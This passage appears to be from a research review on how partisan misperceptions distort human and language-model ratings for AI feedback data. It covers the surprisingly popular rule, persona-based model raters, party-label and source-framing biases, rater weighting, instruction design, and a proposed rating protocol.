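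All of this concerns short notes about misleading posts, and those notes usually rest on facts that a reader can check. Nobody seems to have tested whether bridging scores would improve an AI model's answers to moral questions.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

The "surprisingly popular" rule uses raters' guesses about each other's answers as data. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people what the answer is and what share of other people will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

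The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to get it wrong. The actual share of yes votes is lower than predicted, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

Prelec and colleagues prove that this works for yes-or-no questions under certain conditions. Let $v$ be the share of people who vote for the correct answer, and $w$ the share who would vote for it if it were false. Because people vote on evidence, $v$ is larger than $w$. Someone who gives the correct answer a probability $b$ will predict that its share of the vote is

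$$b\,v + (1-b)\,w \le v$$

Unless everyone is certain of the correct answer, the average prediction falls below $v$, and the correct answer does better than expected.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on the trivia questions, which Mechanical Turk workers answered. Most of the workers' average predictions of how others would answer were close to an even split, so they gave the rule little information beyond the votes themselves. The improvement may also be small with feedback raters who have only a vague idea of how others will answer.

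The rule could correct the label in the first invented example, where 57.5% of raters in an even pool wrongly say that most Republicans would find the comment offensive. Suppose Democrats expect 80% of raters to say yes, and Republicans, who know the stereotype about them, expect 60%. The average prediction is 70%, which is higher than the actual 57.5%, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule gives the right label. But this works only if Republicans expect the Democrats' mistake. If Republicans assume that Democrats understand them, and therefore predict 30%, the average prediction is 55%. "Yes" is then surprisingly popular, and the rule gives the wrong label.

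False polarization can also make the rule overturn a correct majority. Suppose 70% of the raters in a pool are Democrats, the raters know this, and they are asked whether a response about housing states the law correctly. The response does state it correctly, and 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans say so. But everyone expects 85% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans to say so, the same exaggeration as in the landlord example.

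| Pool | Say the response is correct | Predicted share | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% Democrats | 64% | 67% | Incorrect (wrong) |
| 50% Democrats | 60% | 55% | Correct (right) |

In the first pool, the correct answer gets three points less than predicted, so the rule rejects it. The proof assumes that people know how the vote would go if each answer were true, and a shared exaggeration breaks that assumption.

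Raters can also manipulate the rule by entering a dishonestly low prediction for the answer they want to win, and a committed partisan might be tempted to do so. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people in a way that rewards honest answers, and *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) develops a related method for people who answer strategically.

The guarantee does not apply to moral questions. If raters say whether they approve of the landlord response, their votes are not evidence about a hidden fact, so $w$, the share who would vote for the correct answer if it were false, has no meaning. The rule still produces an answer. In an even pool, 60% approve and the average prediction is 55%, so the rule picks "approve". If people instead expected 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans to approve, the average prediction would be 65%, and the rule would pick "disapprove". The label would change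 because of raters' misperceptions of each other, although nobody had changed their mind about the response.

Prelec and colleagues suggest that the rule could also help panels judge artistic merit or settle legal disputes, but they tested it only on questions with known answers, which for art meant the market price.

There is a correct answer to whether most Republicans would find a comment offensive, so the rule suits vicarious ratings better than first-person ones. But it needs raters who know the answer, and Republicans are the obvious candidates. A developer who has recruited enough Republicans could ask them directly what offends them.

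## Do language models that stand in for raters exaggerate party differences?

A developer who cannot recruit enough Republicans may ask a language model to answer as one. Models already do much of the labeling that people used to do, often about as well. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the coding from 14 political science papers with 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and the texts they coded differently from people were mostly ones that people also disagreed about. However, a model could match most human codings and still misjudge how Republicans would code the few texts on which the parties differ.

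Some teams give the model a persona. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) describes a system that tells a model it is, for example, a Muslim or a Catholic working as a data annotator, then asks it to find hate speech in tweets. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) used left-wing and right-wing personas. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, flagged more of the attacks on the persona's own side. With a left-wing persona, a smaller Llama model flagged more comments, whichever side they attacked. Real partisans may also be quicker to notice attacks on their own side, so these gaps do not necessarily exaggerate party differences.

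A model given a Republican persona can only estimate what a Republican would answer from the text it learned from, which includes a lot that Democrats wrote about Republicans. Its answer is therefore a vicarious rating, although it looks like a first-person one because the prompt asks what "you" think. It can contain the same errors as a human rater's guess.

### The Austrian party labels again

Models can also use party labels when they haven't been given a persona. In the Austrian experiment, human coders classified statements about immigration. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Because a model can start afresh for each question, they could show every model all 200 statements with each of the four party labels and with no label. The table shows how three of the labels changed the models' codings, in percentage points, compared with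 no label.

| Label | Positive | Neutral or unclear | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (center left) | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (radical right) | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The human coders had reacted only to the Green and Freedom Party labels, but the models also reacted to the Social Democratic label. The center-right People's Party label pushed the models' ratings slightly toward "negative", though this effect was clear only after the researchers controlled for differences between the statements.

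It is harder to say how much more strongly the models reacted. The Freedom Party coefficient was −0.75 for the human coders, while for the models it was −0.72 in one analysis and −2.93 in another. The human figure and the −2.93 come from analyses that control for each statement, and the −0.72 does not. A logit coefficient measures an effect relative to the variation that the analysis leaves unexplained. Controlling for each statement removes much of that variation, so the coefficient grows even though the label changes the same number of answers. The similarity between −0.75 and −0.72 therefore does not mean that the models behave just like people. Nor does the −2.93 mean that they are four times as biased, because the models answered much more consistently than people do, which also makes a coefficient larger.

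Percentages are a better guide. For the ambiguous statement in the earlier example, the human coefficient corresponds to an 18-point increase in the chance of a negative coding. The models' 17.2 points is an average over all the statements, including clear ones that a label can hardly affect, so the models probably did react more strongly than the human coders. Vallejo Vera and Driggers also estimate that the two GPT models were 25 to 27 points more likely than people to code Freedom Party statements as negative. But these models gave more negative codings even without labels, so the label explains only part of that difference.

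When given the Social Democratic label, GPT-4o changed 18% of its codings from neutral to positive and none from neutral to negative. Human coders changed theirs about equally often in both directions, so their changes, unlike the model's, would mostly cancel out over many judgments.

Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. With that instruction, the Green and Social Democratic labels pushed codings even further toward "positive". The labels made no consistent difference on a second set of 200 statements, which mostly covered less divisive topics. The models seem to have used the labels to fill in each party's expected position on immigration, as the human coders may have done.

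### Models that judge named sources

Developers also use models to score responses, which is closer to preference rating. Several experiments have varied the supposed author of a text, but the labels named nationalities or AI models, not parties.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on social and political topics. When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The largest drop, about 6 points, was in the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner. Its agreement fell by 23 points on statements about the war in Ukraine but rose by one point on those about the war in Gaza.

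In one example, Deepseek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its output explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. This suggests that the model marked the statement down because it didn't match the view expected of the author, rather than because of a general bias against Chinese authors. A model that treated parties this way might mark down a Republican's argument for gun control because Republicans are expected to oppose it. The resulting data would underrate Republicans who disagree with their party, and so make the party look more uniform than it is.

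Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that ten models scored work higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had produced it. Without labels, the models did not favor their own work. But *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored texts an average of 0.28 higher when they carried a rival's label, while Google's model scored them 0.18 lower.

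The direction of a source effect therefore depends on the model. A thousand judgments from one model are more like a thousand judgments from one rater than one judgment from each of a thousand people, so if that model has a source penalty, it will affect every label.

### Bots that speak for a party

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of partisans' own answers, their opponents' guesses and a model's answers. The researchers asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans on Prolific how far they agreed with six statements about environmentally friendly buying, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants then guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the six statements, with a short prompt to answer as a typical Democrat or Republican.

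| | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 3.73 | 4.15 | 0.42 |
| The other party's guesses | 2.16 | 3.96 | 1.80 |
| The bot for that party | 3.08 | 4.58 | 1.49 |

Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented, and the gap between them was about three and a half times the real one. Replacing a rater pool with the bots would have overstated the gap by 1.07 points, 0.64 from the Republican bot and 0.43 from the Democratic one.

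The Republican bot was much more accurate than Democrats' average guess about Republicans, which was 1.57 points too low. But the Democratic bot was less accurate than Republicans' average guess about Democrats, which was only 0.19 points too low. Some of the Republican bot's error may come from the benchmark, because Prolific's users lean liberal and its Republicans may care more about the environment than Republicans elsewhere.

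The participants then spent ten minutes talking to the other party's bot about environmental policy, and afterwards their guesses were 0.39 points closer to the truth on average. Both parties improved, Democrats more than Republicans. Republicans could improve even though their average guess had been better than the bot's, because an average can be nearly right while many individual guesses are far off. The study had no control group that skipped the conversation, so part of the gain could come from answering the same questions twice.

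In a separate experiment with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation with a Republican bot raised warmth toward Republicans by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about cats and dogs. A week later, the difference was about one point. The follow-up measured warmth, so it does not show how long beliefs stay more accurate.

Lira Luttges and colleagues point out that a guide only has to be less wrong than the person it is helping. That standard is reasonable for a conversation but not for a dataset. If a developer uses the Republican bot's answers as Republican ratings, the bot's errors go into the data even if Democrats would have made larger ones.

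### Where do the parties stand?

The problem persists when researchers ask a model directly about the parties, without a persona. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked six models to place Democrats and Republicans on ten questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey. Survey participants had given their own answers and also said where they thought the parties stood.

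On the nine questions with a seven-point scale, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' own answers averaged 1.1 points. People placed the parties 1.5 points apart, Llama 2 placed them 2.2 points apart, and GPT-3.5 placed them 3.7 points apart. All six models overstated the gap on average, and by more than people did.

These figures probably overstate how much the models exaggerate. The survey data combine answers from several decades, including years when the parties were closer together, while a model may well describe today's parties. A question about where "Republicans" stand can also be read as referring to the party's politicians, who may be more extreme than its voters. A model that described the politicians' positions correctly would then seem to be exaggerating.

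The results were more mixed on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Most of the models overstated how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority, but the models showed little distortion on harm and purity, and Llama 3 8B rated Republicans too low on several foundations. Human participants in the study by Graham and colleagues overstated the gap on every foundation.

Jeoung and colleagues also tried warning the models about stereotypes, asking them for reasons, and asking them to revise their answers. These prompts usually lowered a score for how heavily a model's answers relied on the traits that most distinguish one party from the other. But a model with a low score can still be inaccurate. Before any warning, Qwen2.5 scored 11, lower than the 18 for real survey answers, and it still overstated the gap between the parties.

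In one small comparison, Llama 2 tended to place Republicans further from Democrats after training on human feedback than before. Feedback training could therefore add to the exaggeration. However, the version without feedback training was not reliably more accurate. On government aid to Black Americans, it gave Republicans a score of 1, the most supportive answer possible, when their real average was 5.1.

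### Personas that are too alike

A model can also get a party's average right but make its members too similar. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) gave models detailed life stories and tested whether the resulting personas saw the two parties as real partisans do. In one test, the personas rated Democrats and Republicans on traits such as morality and intelligence.

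Real Democrats and Republicans differed by 1.63 points in how they rated Democrats. Personas that ran on GPT-4o differed by 1.26, which is too small a gap. But the effect size, Cohen's $d$, was 3.63 for the personas and only 2.21 for people. Cohen's $d$ is the gap divided by the standard deviation within the groups, so

$$\text{standard deviation} = \frac{\text{gap}}{d} \qquad \frac{1.63}{2.21} = 0.74 \text{ for people} \qquad \frac{1.26}{3.63} = 0.35 \text{ for GPT-4o}$$

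The personas' ratings were less than half as spread out as real people's. Participants who placed tokens in the study by Dias and colleagues underestimated the spread by about as much, and in both cases the error can exaggerate gaps in approval.

Simulated answers also vary too little, which makes them look more certain than they are. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) used GPT-3.5 to simulate how warmly partisans feel toward various groups, generating as many answers as the real survey had. The margins of error calculated from the simulated answers included the true average in only 3% of cases.

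Kang and colleagues got very unstable results when they gave language models short personas. One test measured how much partisans overestimate the other party's extremity when rating the two sides. The human figure for Republicans was 1.18 points. When the persona was just a list of facts such as age and party, Qwen2.5 produced 4.50 and Llama 3.1 produced −0.77, which has the wrong sign. With long life stories written as interviews, the two models produced 1.06 and 1.01. The same stories worked less well for Democrats, where Llama 3.1 reproduced only about a fifth of the human effect size.

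### Imitating a mistake or avoiding it

Kang and colleagues count a persona as successful when it makes the same mistakes about the other party as real people do. This is the right test for researchers who want to simulate polarization, but a developer who wants to know what Republicans think needs a model that avoids those mistakes. In the landlord example, half of Republicans approve of the response but people guess 25%, so the researchers would want an estimate of 25% and the developer would want 50%.

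| Question for the model | Best imitation of people | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| As a Republican, do you approve? | Yes, half of the time | Yes, half of the time |
| As a Democrat, what share of Republicans would approve? | 25% | 50% |

Imitating partisans faithfully and describing party differences accurately are compatible aims when a persona gives only its own views, but they conflict when it has to describe the other party. A better imitation of a Democrat would then add more false polarization to the data. A developer who chose a model for doing well on tests like those of Kang and colleagues could get one that is poorly suited to predicting what offends Republicans.

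### Do newer models still do this?

Many of the models in these studies are old. GPT-3.5, which was also tried as a rater in the YouTube comments study, is several generations behind, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 are no longer current either. There are fewer results on newer models, from 2026, and not all of them show exaggeration.

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from the answers of real ANES participants and tested them on four models, including GPT-5.4 mini. They report their main results for the older GPT-4o mini and found similar results for the other models. Answering as each persona, the models rated both parties on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between the two ratings was about 15 points larger than among the real participants.

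The cause seems to have been how the researchers turned survey answers into instructions. The persona included a line saying "You hate" a group if the participant had given it 10 points or fewer, and "You love" a group if they had given it 90 or more. When Michailidis and colleagues removed these lines, the difference fell to the real value.

But removing them did not change how the personas described people. Every Democratic persona still called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican personas said the same about Democrats. These judgments softened only when the researchers also removed the line stating the persona's party, and by then the difference in warmth had become too small. ANES has no matching questions about these traits, so the size of the error is unknown, though real partisans are very unlikely to be unanimous. A developer who adjusted a persona until it matched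 the survey on one question could still get exaggerated answers to another.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found the opposite error in a different task. When three models classified the political stance of texts, all of them softened strong judgments toward neutral. This could make a recorded gap smaller, whereas personas tend to make it larger. A developer who used a model both to classify responses and to stand in for raters might therefore understate how strongly a response takes a side and overstate how differently Democrats and Republicans would react to it.

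## Which changes to recruitment and instructions would help?

Language models are poor substitutes for missing Republican raters, and no formula for combining ratings removes every error already in the data. The alternative is to collect better ratings, but few of the possible changes to recruitment and instructions have direct supporting evidence.

### Party quotas and weights

A quota fixes the number of raters from each group in advance. This corrects a lopsided pool, and the cost can be modest. For PARETO, Stray and colleagues wanted 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates from Prolific, with slightly more conservatives because their pilot studies had leaned liberal. They offered $2.25 for a task of about ten minutes, and the liberal and moderate places filled within a few days. They then reopened the survey to conservatives only, at $3.00.

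Quotas do little to reduce the other errors. A pool with equal numbers from each party can still consist of unusually committed partisans. In the earlier example, a balanced pool still gave the wrong label when Democrats had to guess what offends Republicans.

A developer who already has a lopsided dataset can weight it instead. Each rater in a group counts in proportion to

$$w = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the pool}}$$

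Suppose 180 Democrats and 20 Republicans rate the landlord response, and the developer wants the ratings to represent a population split evenly between the parties.

| | Raters | Weight | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 180 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 70% |
| Republicans | 20 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 50% |

Without weights, 68% of the pool approves. With them, the figure is 60%, which is correct. But the answer now depends heavily on 20 people. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision:

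$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{200^2}{180 \times 0.56^2 + 20 \times 5^2} \approx 72$$

Weighting the 200 raters by party reduces the effective sample size to about 72 and increases the margin of error from about 6 points to 11. A pool of 100 raters from each party would have had a margin of about 7. Weighting also leaves the recorded gap at 20 points, with a margin of error of about 23.

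Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested weighting in a simulation in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They started with 3,000 tweets that people had labeled for offensive language and hate speech, and invented a population of annotators that was half strict and half lenient. In one dataset, lenient annotators outnumbered strict ones by two to one, so the researchers duplicated every strict annotation once to make the numbers equal.

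A classifier trained on the adjusted data was about as good as one trained on a representative pool at predicting what share of people would find a tweet offensive. Its accuracy on yes-or-no answers barely changed. Results for hate speech, which was rare in the data, were mixed but looked better on tweets that had divided the original annotators.

The simulation favored weighting in one respect, because its remaining strict annotators were a random sample of all the strict ones, whereas the Republicans on a rating platform are not a random sample of Republicans. If the 20 Republicans in the example are unusually partisan, a weight of 5 increases their influence but does not make them more representative.

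### The less politically engaged

Weights can also correct for political engagement, if raters report their interest in politics and a national survey provides the population figure. In the earlier example, two thirds of the pool was highly engaged, compared with one third of the public, and the recorded gap was 30 points instead of 20. Giving engaged raters a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 2 brings the gap back to 20 but cuts the effective sample size by a third.

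Recruiting more people who are less engaged in politics would avoid that loss, but nobody seems to have tested how to do it for AI ratings. People who avoid politics can also avoid political rating tasks. PARETO disclosed its political topics in the heading of its consent form, as research ethics requires, and some people with little interest in politics may have stopped there. A developer could mix the political items into a longer task covering all kinds of AI responses. The consent form would still have to mention politics, but politics would no longer be the main reason to take part or stay away.

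Less engaged raters probably also have fewer settled opinions. Adding them could shrink the partisan gap partly because more raters would answer at random, so a smaller gap alone would not show that the pool had become more representative.

### Recruiting by position on the issue

Party only roughly predicts what people think about a particular issue. In PARETO, participants' positions on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main left–right division among them. If a developer wants to know whether a response satisfies people on both sides of an issue, it makes more sense to recruit raters by their position on that issue than by party.

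Suppose that 85% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans approve of labor unions. A pool of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans would then contain 65 people who approve of unions and 35 who don't. Recruiting 50 people who approve and 50 who don't would give a better estimate of what the second group thinks about a response on strikes.

But the same pool would misrepresent the parties. If each side's recruits came from the two parties in their natural proportions, only 75% of the pool's Democrats and 31% of its Republicans would approve of unions. Both figures are lower than in the actual parties, and the gap between them is 45 points instead of 40. A developer can use such a pool to compare the two sides, but would need to weight it before comparing the parties.

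Recruiting by position also requires a screening question for every issue. PARETO participants stated their position just before reading the response, which may have made some of them more inclined to defend it. Asking a few days earlier would reduce that risk, but some people wouldn't come back.

### Asking people only for their own view

The change to instructions with the clearest justification is asking raters for their own views instead of guesses about the other party's views, because this keeps their false beliefs about that party out of the data. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* similarly concludes that a developer has to recruit a group's own members if no other group can reliably speak for them.

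Guesses about what offends other people can even look more reliable than personal ratings. In that study, Republicans agreed with each other slightly more about what would offend Democrats (an alpha of 0.16) than about what they personally found offensive (0.14).

Measuring a party's approval of a single response takes many raters. When about half of a party approves of a response, six raters from that party give a margin of error of roughly 40 percentage points, and 100 raters give roughly 10. With a budget for 1,200 Republican ratings, a developer can cover 200 responses with six ratings each or 12 responses with 100 each. Six ratings per response may be enough to train a reward model, which learns from patterns across many items, but they aren't enough to decide whether Republicans accept one particular response.

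### Hiding the source without hiding the meaning

Hiding the names of models and companies, as PARETO does, keeps raters from penalizing a source because of its name, and takes almost no effort. Removing cues from the text itself is harder. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) replaced words such as "capitalism" and "socialism" with BLANK before ten annotators classified the articles as socialist, neutral or capitalist. This shows that masking is practical, but not that it improved the labels.

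Masking the speaker can also remove context that raters need. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) found a slight party bias in how Americans labeled statements about climate change, which might seem a reason to mask the speaker. But one of the statements that divided annotators most was "The global warming debate is over", and its meaning seems to depend on who says it. A climate scientist would probably mean that the evidence for global warming is conclusive, while a skeptic could mean the opposite.

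The wording of an AI response may be part of what raters should judge. "Illegal aliens" and "undocumented neighbors" are both slanted, and replacing either phrase with a blank would hide the slant. A better approach is to write a second version of the response in plainer words and randomly assign each rater to one version. Comparing the ratings shows how much the phrase affects each party's ratings, but not whether raters were reacting to the phrase itself or to a suspected source.

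### Separating fairness from agreement

Raters who have only one scale may give a response a low score because they disagree with its conclusion, even if it treats their side fairly. Asking about fairness separately lets them record that disagreement apart from their judgment of fairness.

The small difference between approval and fairness ratings in PARETO is only weak evidence that asking about the two separately works, because participants answered both questions on the same screen. A developer could ask different raters each question, which would double the number of raters, or make the fairness question more concrete by asking whether the response states the rater's own view in a way they would accept.

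Factual claims need a different instruction, which is to search for evidence before judging. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, had liberal and conservative raters judge 374 articles. Some only read the article, some also had to search for evidence and link to the best they found, and some reviewed links that other raters had collected. Searching and reviewing both reduced partisan disagreement, and searching brought the judgments closest to those of journalists. Searching takes longer and can't settle a dispute about values, but it could help with a response that mixes factual claims and value judgments, such as one claiming that crime rose and that sentences should therefore be longer.

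### Personal reactions or a written standard

In 2021, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues named two kinds of annotation instructions in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive instructions ask raters for their own beliefs, while prescriptive instructions ask them to apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines. Many dataset creators had not made clear which kind they had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to one of three sets of instructions for the same 200 Twitter posts.

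| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (full guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

In one experiment, telling people to apply criteria made no difference when the criteria were a short definition, apparently because people fell back on their own views. With detailed guidelines, they agreed on almost everything. The experiment did not compare Democrats with Republicans, so it shows that detailed guidelines can remove most disagreement in general, but only suggests that they would remove partisan disagreement.

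Later tests show that the content of the instructions matters more than their length. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) compared clear rules, incomplete rules and vaguer guidance for labeling images. Of the annotators given clear rules, 56% said the instructions had helped a lot, compared with 43% of those given vague guidance and 40% of those given incomplete rules. These figures measure how helpful people found the instructions, and the images were unrelated to party politics.

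In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a political one. They asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale, and randomly varied the definitions. The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 when the definition was about biased word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that hides who did what, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. Lengthening the definitions changed the ratings much less, and only for linguistic bias. The choice of definition usually mattered most for borderline articles, and it affected the ratings of four language models even more than those of people.

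Even with a definition, agreement was often poor. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.11 for gender bias. The longer definitions added more explanation of the same idea but no rulings on difficult cases, which may be why they didn't produce the agreement that Röttger and colleagues saw with full guidelines.

Wessel and colleagues also estimate that raters' political orientation changed the ratings by no more than 0.10 points. If that figure refers to one step on their eight-point political scale, people at opposite ends could differ by up to 0.7 points. Every rater had a definition, so the study can't show that the definitions kept the political differences small.

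A strict standard makes labels more consistent, but the labels no longer show whether raters agree with the standard itself. Suppose the guidelines for the landlord response say that an answer is acceptable if it lets landlords consider recent violent offenses. About 95% of raters in each party might then mark it as acceptable. The recorded gap would be zero, even though the actual approval rates would still be 70% and 50%. A strict standard therefore suits a company that needs to enforce its own policy consistently, but not one that wants to know what Republicans think.

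Written guidelines at least let outsiders see and challenge the rules raters follow. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the guideline behind each label, information that annotation projects usually lose. A developer could then find the guidelines that decide the most contested items and ask members of each party whether they accept those guidelines.

### Correcting beliefs about the other party

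If raters have to guess what the other party thinks, correcting their beliefs about that party should improve their guesses. In the experiment by Puryear and colleagues, a single stranger's answers were enough to lower people's estimates. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* describes a larger test, from March 2025, of how best to present the correction.

The 239 Democrats and 244 Republicans guessed how strongly the average member of the other party supported ten actions, such as using violence for political goals, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their guesses were too high by 25 to 46 points on average. The researchers then showed some of them real survey results as an average alone, an average with an interval covering the middle 75% of answers, or an average with a dot for each person's answer. A control group saw only its own guesses. Everyone then reported their own support for the same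 actions.

| Participants saw | Change in own support for violence | Change in own support for undemocratic practices |
|---|---|---|
| The average | −2.6 | −3.1 |
| The average and an interval | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| The average and every answer | −4.3 | −5.7 |

These are estimates from a statistical model, in points relative to the control group. In a simpler analysis, only the group with the −5.7 estimate differed clearly from the control group. The researchers had expected the full set of answers to weaken the correction by drawing attention to extremists, but people may instead have noticed the large cluster of dots near zero. An interval could have weakened the correction if people whose guess fell inside it concluded they had been right.

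For vicarious ratings, people's beliefs about the other party afterwards matter more than their own attitudes. They remembered the average support for undemocratic practices almost perfectly, but still overestimated support for violence by 17 points. They also overestimated the share of the other party that had answered above 50, by 22 points for violence and 28 for undemocratic practices. People who had seen the interval did worst. Since vicarious questions often ask about shares ("would most Republicans find this offensive?"), a correction could fix raters' estimates of the average but leave much of their error about shares.

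Some participants rejected the data. Participants whose guesses were further off trusted the survey less, and 16 wrote that the other party's respondents must have lied.

Outside a laboratory, people also hear messages that undercut such corrections. *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (Druckman, 2022) tested a similar correction on 1,384 partisans. Some also read that polls can be unreliable, and others read evidence that made the other party look bad.

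| Participants saw | Own support for violence | Own support for undemocratic practices |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| Correction | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Correction and a warning about polls | 14.5 | 26.1 |
| Correction and contrary evidence | 12.8 | 24.4 |

The added information removed most of the benefit, though it may have had less effect on beliefs about the other party. Participants always answered the questions on violence first, and received any correction there, before guessing the other party's support for undemocratic practices. The average guess was 58 without a correction, 49 after the correction on violence, 49 when that correction came with the warning about polls, and 52 when it came with contrary evidence. Druckman suggests that the first correction may have carried over to the second set of guesses. If so, a correction that no longer changes people's attitudes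 might still improve their vicarious ratings.

Any benefit may also fade with time. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue with a chatbot. Talking to one that posed as a member of the other party and agreed with them reduced the distance they saw between the parties by 19%, compared with talking to an agreeable chatbot from their own party. At least four weeks later, the difference was gone. A chatbot that agrees with everyone is also inaccurate evidence about the other party, so talking to one could make people underestimate real disagreement.

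Nobody seems to have tested whether correcting raters' beliefs improves their annotations, so the benefit is inferred from studies of attitudes and beliefs. *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) includes a proposal for randomized tests of ways to reduce bias before, during and after annotation. Corrections may also increase disagreement on political topics, as thinking about a threatening group can. It makes sense to limit corrections to raters who have to guess about the other party, and to use corrections in first-person tasks only as an experiment.

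### Paying for accuracy

A vicarious rating has a right answer. If a Democrat guesses what share of Republicans would approve of a response, the developer can ask Republicans and pay according to the error. Let $g$ be the guess, $s$ the true share and $b$ the largest possible bonus:

$$\text{bonus} = b\,\left[1 - (g - s)^2\right]$$

Under this rule, a rater who wants to maximize the expected bonus should report their honest average estimate. It works even if the developer has asked only a few Republicans. If $\hat{s}$ is the share in that small sample, then on average

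$$E\left[(g - \hat{s})^2\right] = (g - s)^2 + \text{Var}(\hat{s})$$

The second term lowers everyone's expected bonus by the same amount, so the best guess is still the true share. The developer also needs Republican answers for only some items, as long as raters don't know which ones.

Paying raters for accuracy can discourage insults and careless answers, but it can't give them knowledge they don't have. With a $1 bonus, someone who guesses 25% when the correct answer is 50% still gets 94 cents, so the penalty for errors would have to be steeper. The small bonus that Puryear and colleagues offered made little difference, although payments have had larger effects on factual questions.

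Developers can pay raters for time and attention, and check whether they give similar answers when they rate the same item again later. Paying for accuracy wouldn't work because developers have no correct answers to compare first-person ratings with. If they paid Republicans for matching other Republicans, each rater would have an incentive to report what they think Republicans believe. Partisans stereotype their own side too, so the payment would introduce the error that first-person questions avoid.

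### A protocol for one project

A hypothetical developer wants to know how acceptable Democrats and Republicans find 200 AI responses on housing, policing and abortion. The developer currently uses whichever raters the platform supplies, shows them the model's name and asks, "Would most people find this response acceptable?" The developer could revise this process as follows.

1. A week before the task, a screening survey asks people for their party, their interest in politics and their position on each issue. The developer recruits equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and uses a national survey to set the share of highly engaged people in each party.
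2. The developer adds 200 ordinary responses, such as recipes and travel plans, and reports their results separately from those on contested issues.
3. Raters don't see the model's name. Where a response contains a phrase typical of one party, half of the raters see a plainer version.
4. Raters answer "Do you approve of this response?" and can choose "no opinion". A different group of raters says whether the response represents their own view fairly.
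5. Nobody in these groups guesses what the other party thinks. If the developer can't find enough members of a party for some items, a separate team makes the guesses and earns a bonus for accuracy on items with known answers.
6. If the company also has a content policy, another team applies it and notes which rule decided each label. Members of both parties then say whether they accept the rules that decided the most items.
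7. The dataset keeps each party's ratings next to the combined label.

To find out whether this works, the developer needs to compare it with the old method. Twenty of the contested responses would be enough for a first test. The developer recruits one pool in the usual way and another by the new rules, then randomly gives half of each pool the old instructions and half the new ones. Each of the four resulting groups needs about 100 ratings of every response from members of each party, or 16,000 ratings in total. At PARETO's higher rate of $3.00 for four responses, they would cost about $12,000 before platform fees. The estimated effect of the instructions on the average gap would have a margin of error of about 3 points, or somewhat more because each person rates several responses.

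The developer also needs a benchmark. A survey company could show the same 20 responses to Democrats and Republicans chosen at random from the whole population, leaving out the model names and giving people plenty of time to answer. Their answers would only approximate the parties' considered judgments, but they would not depend on who signs up for rating work.

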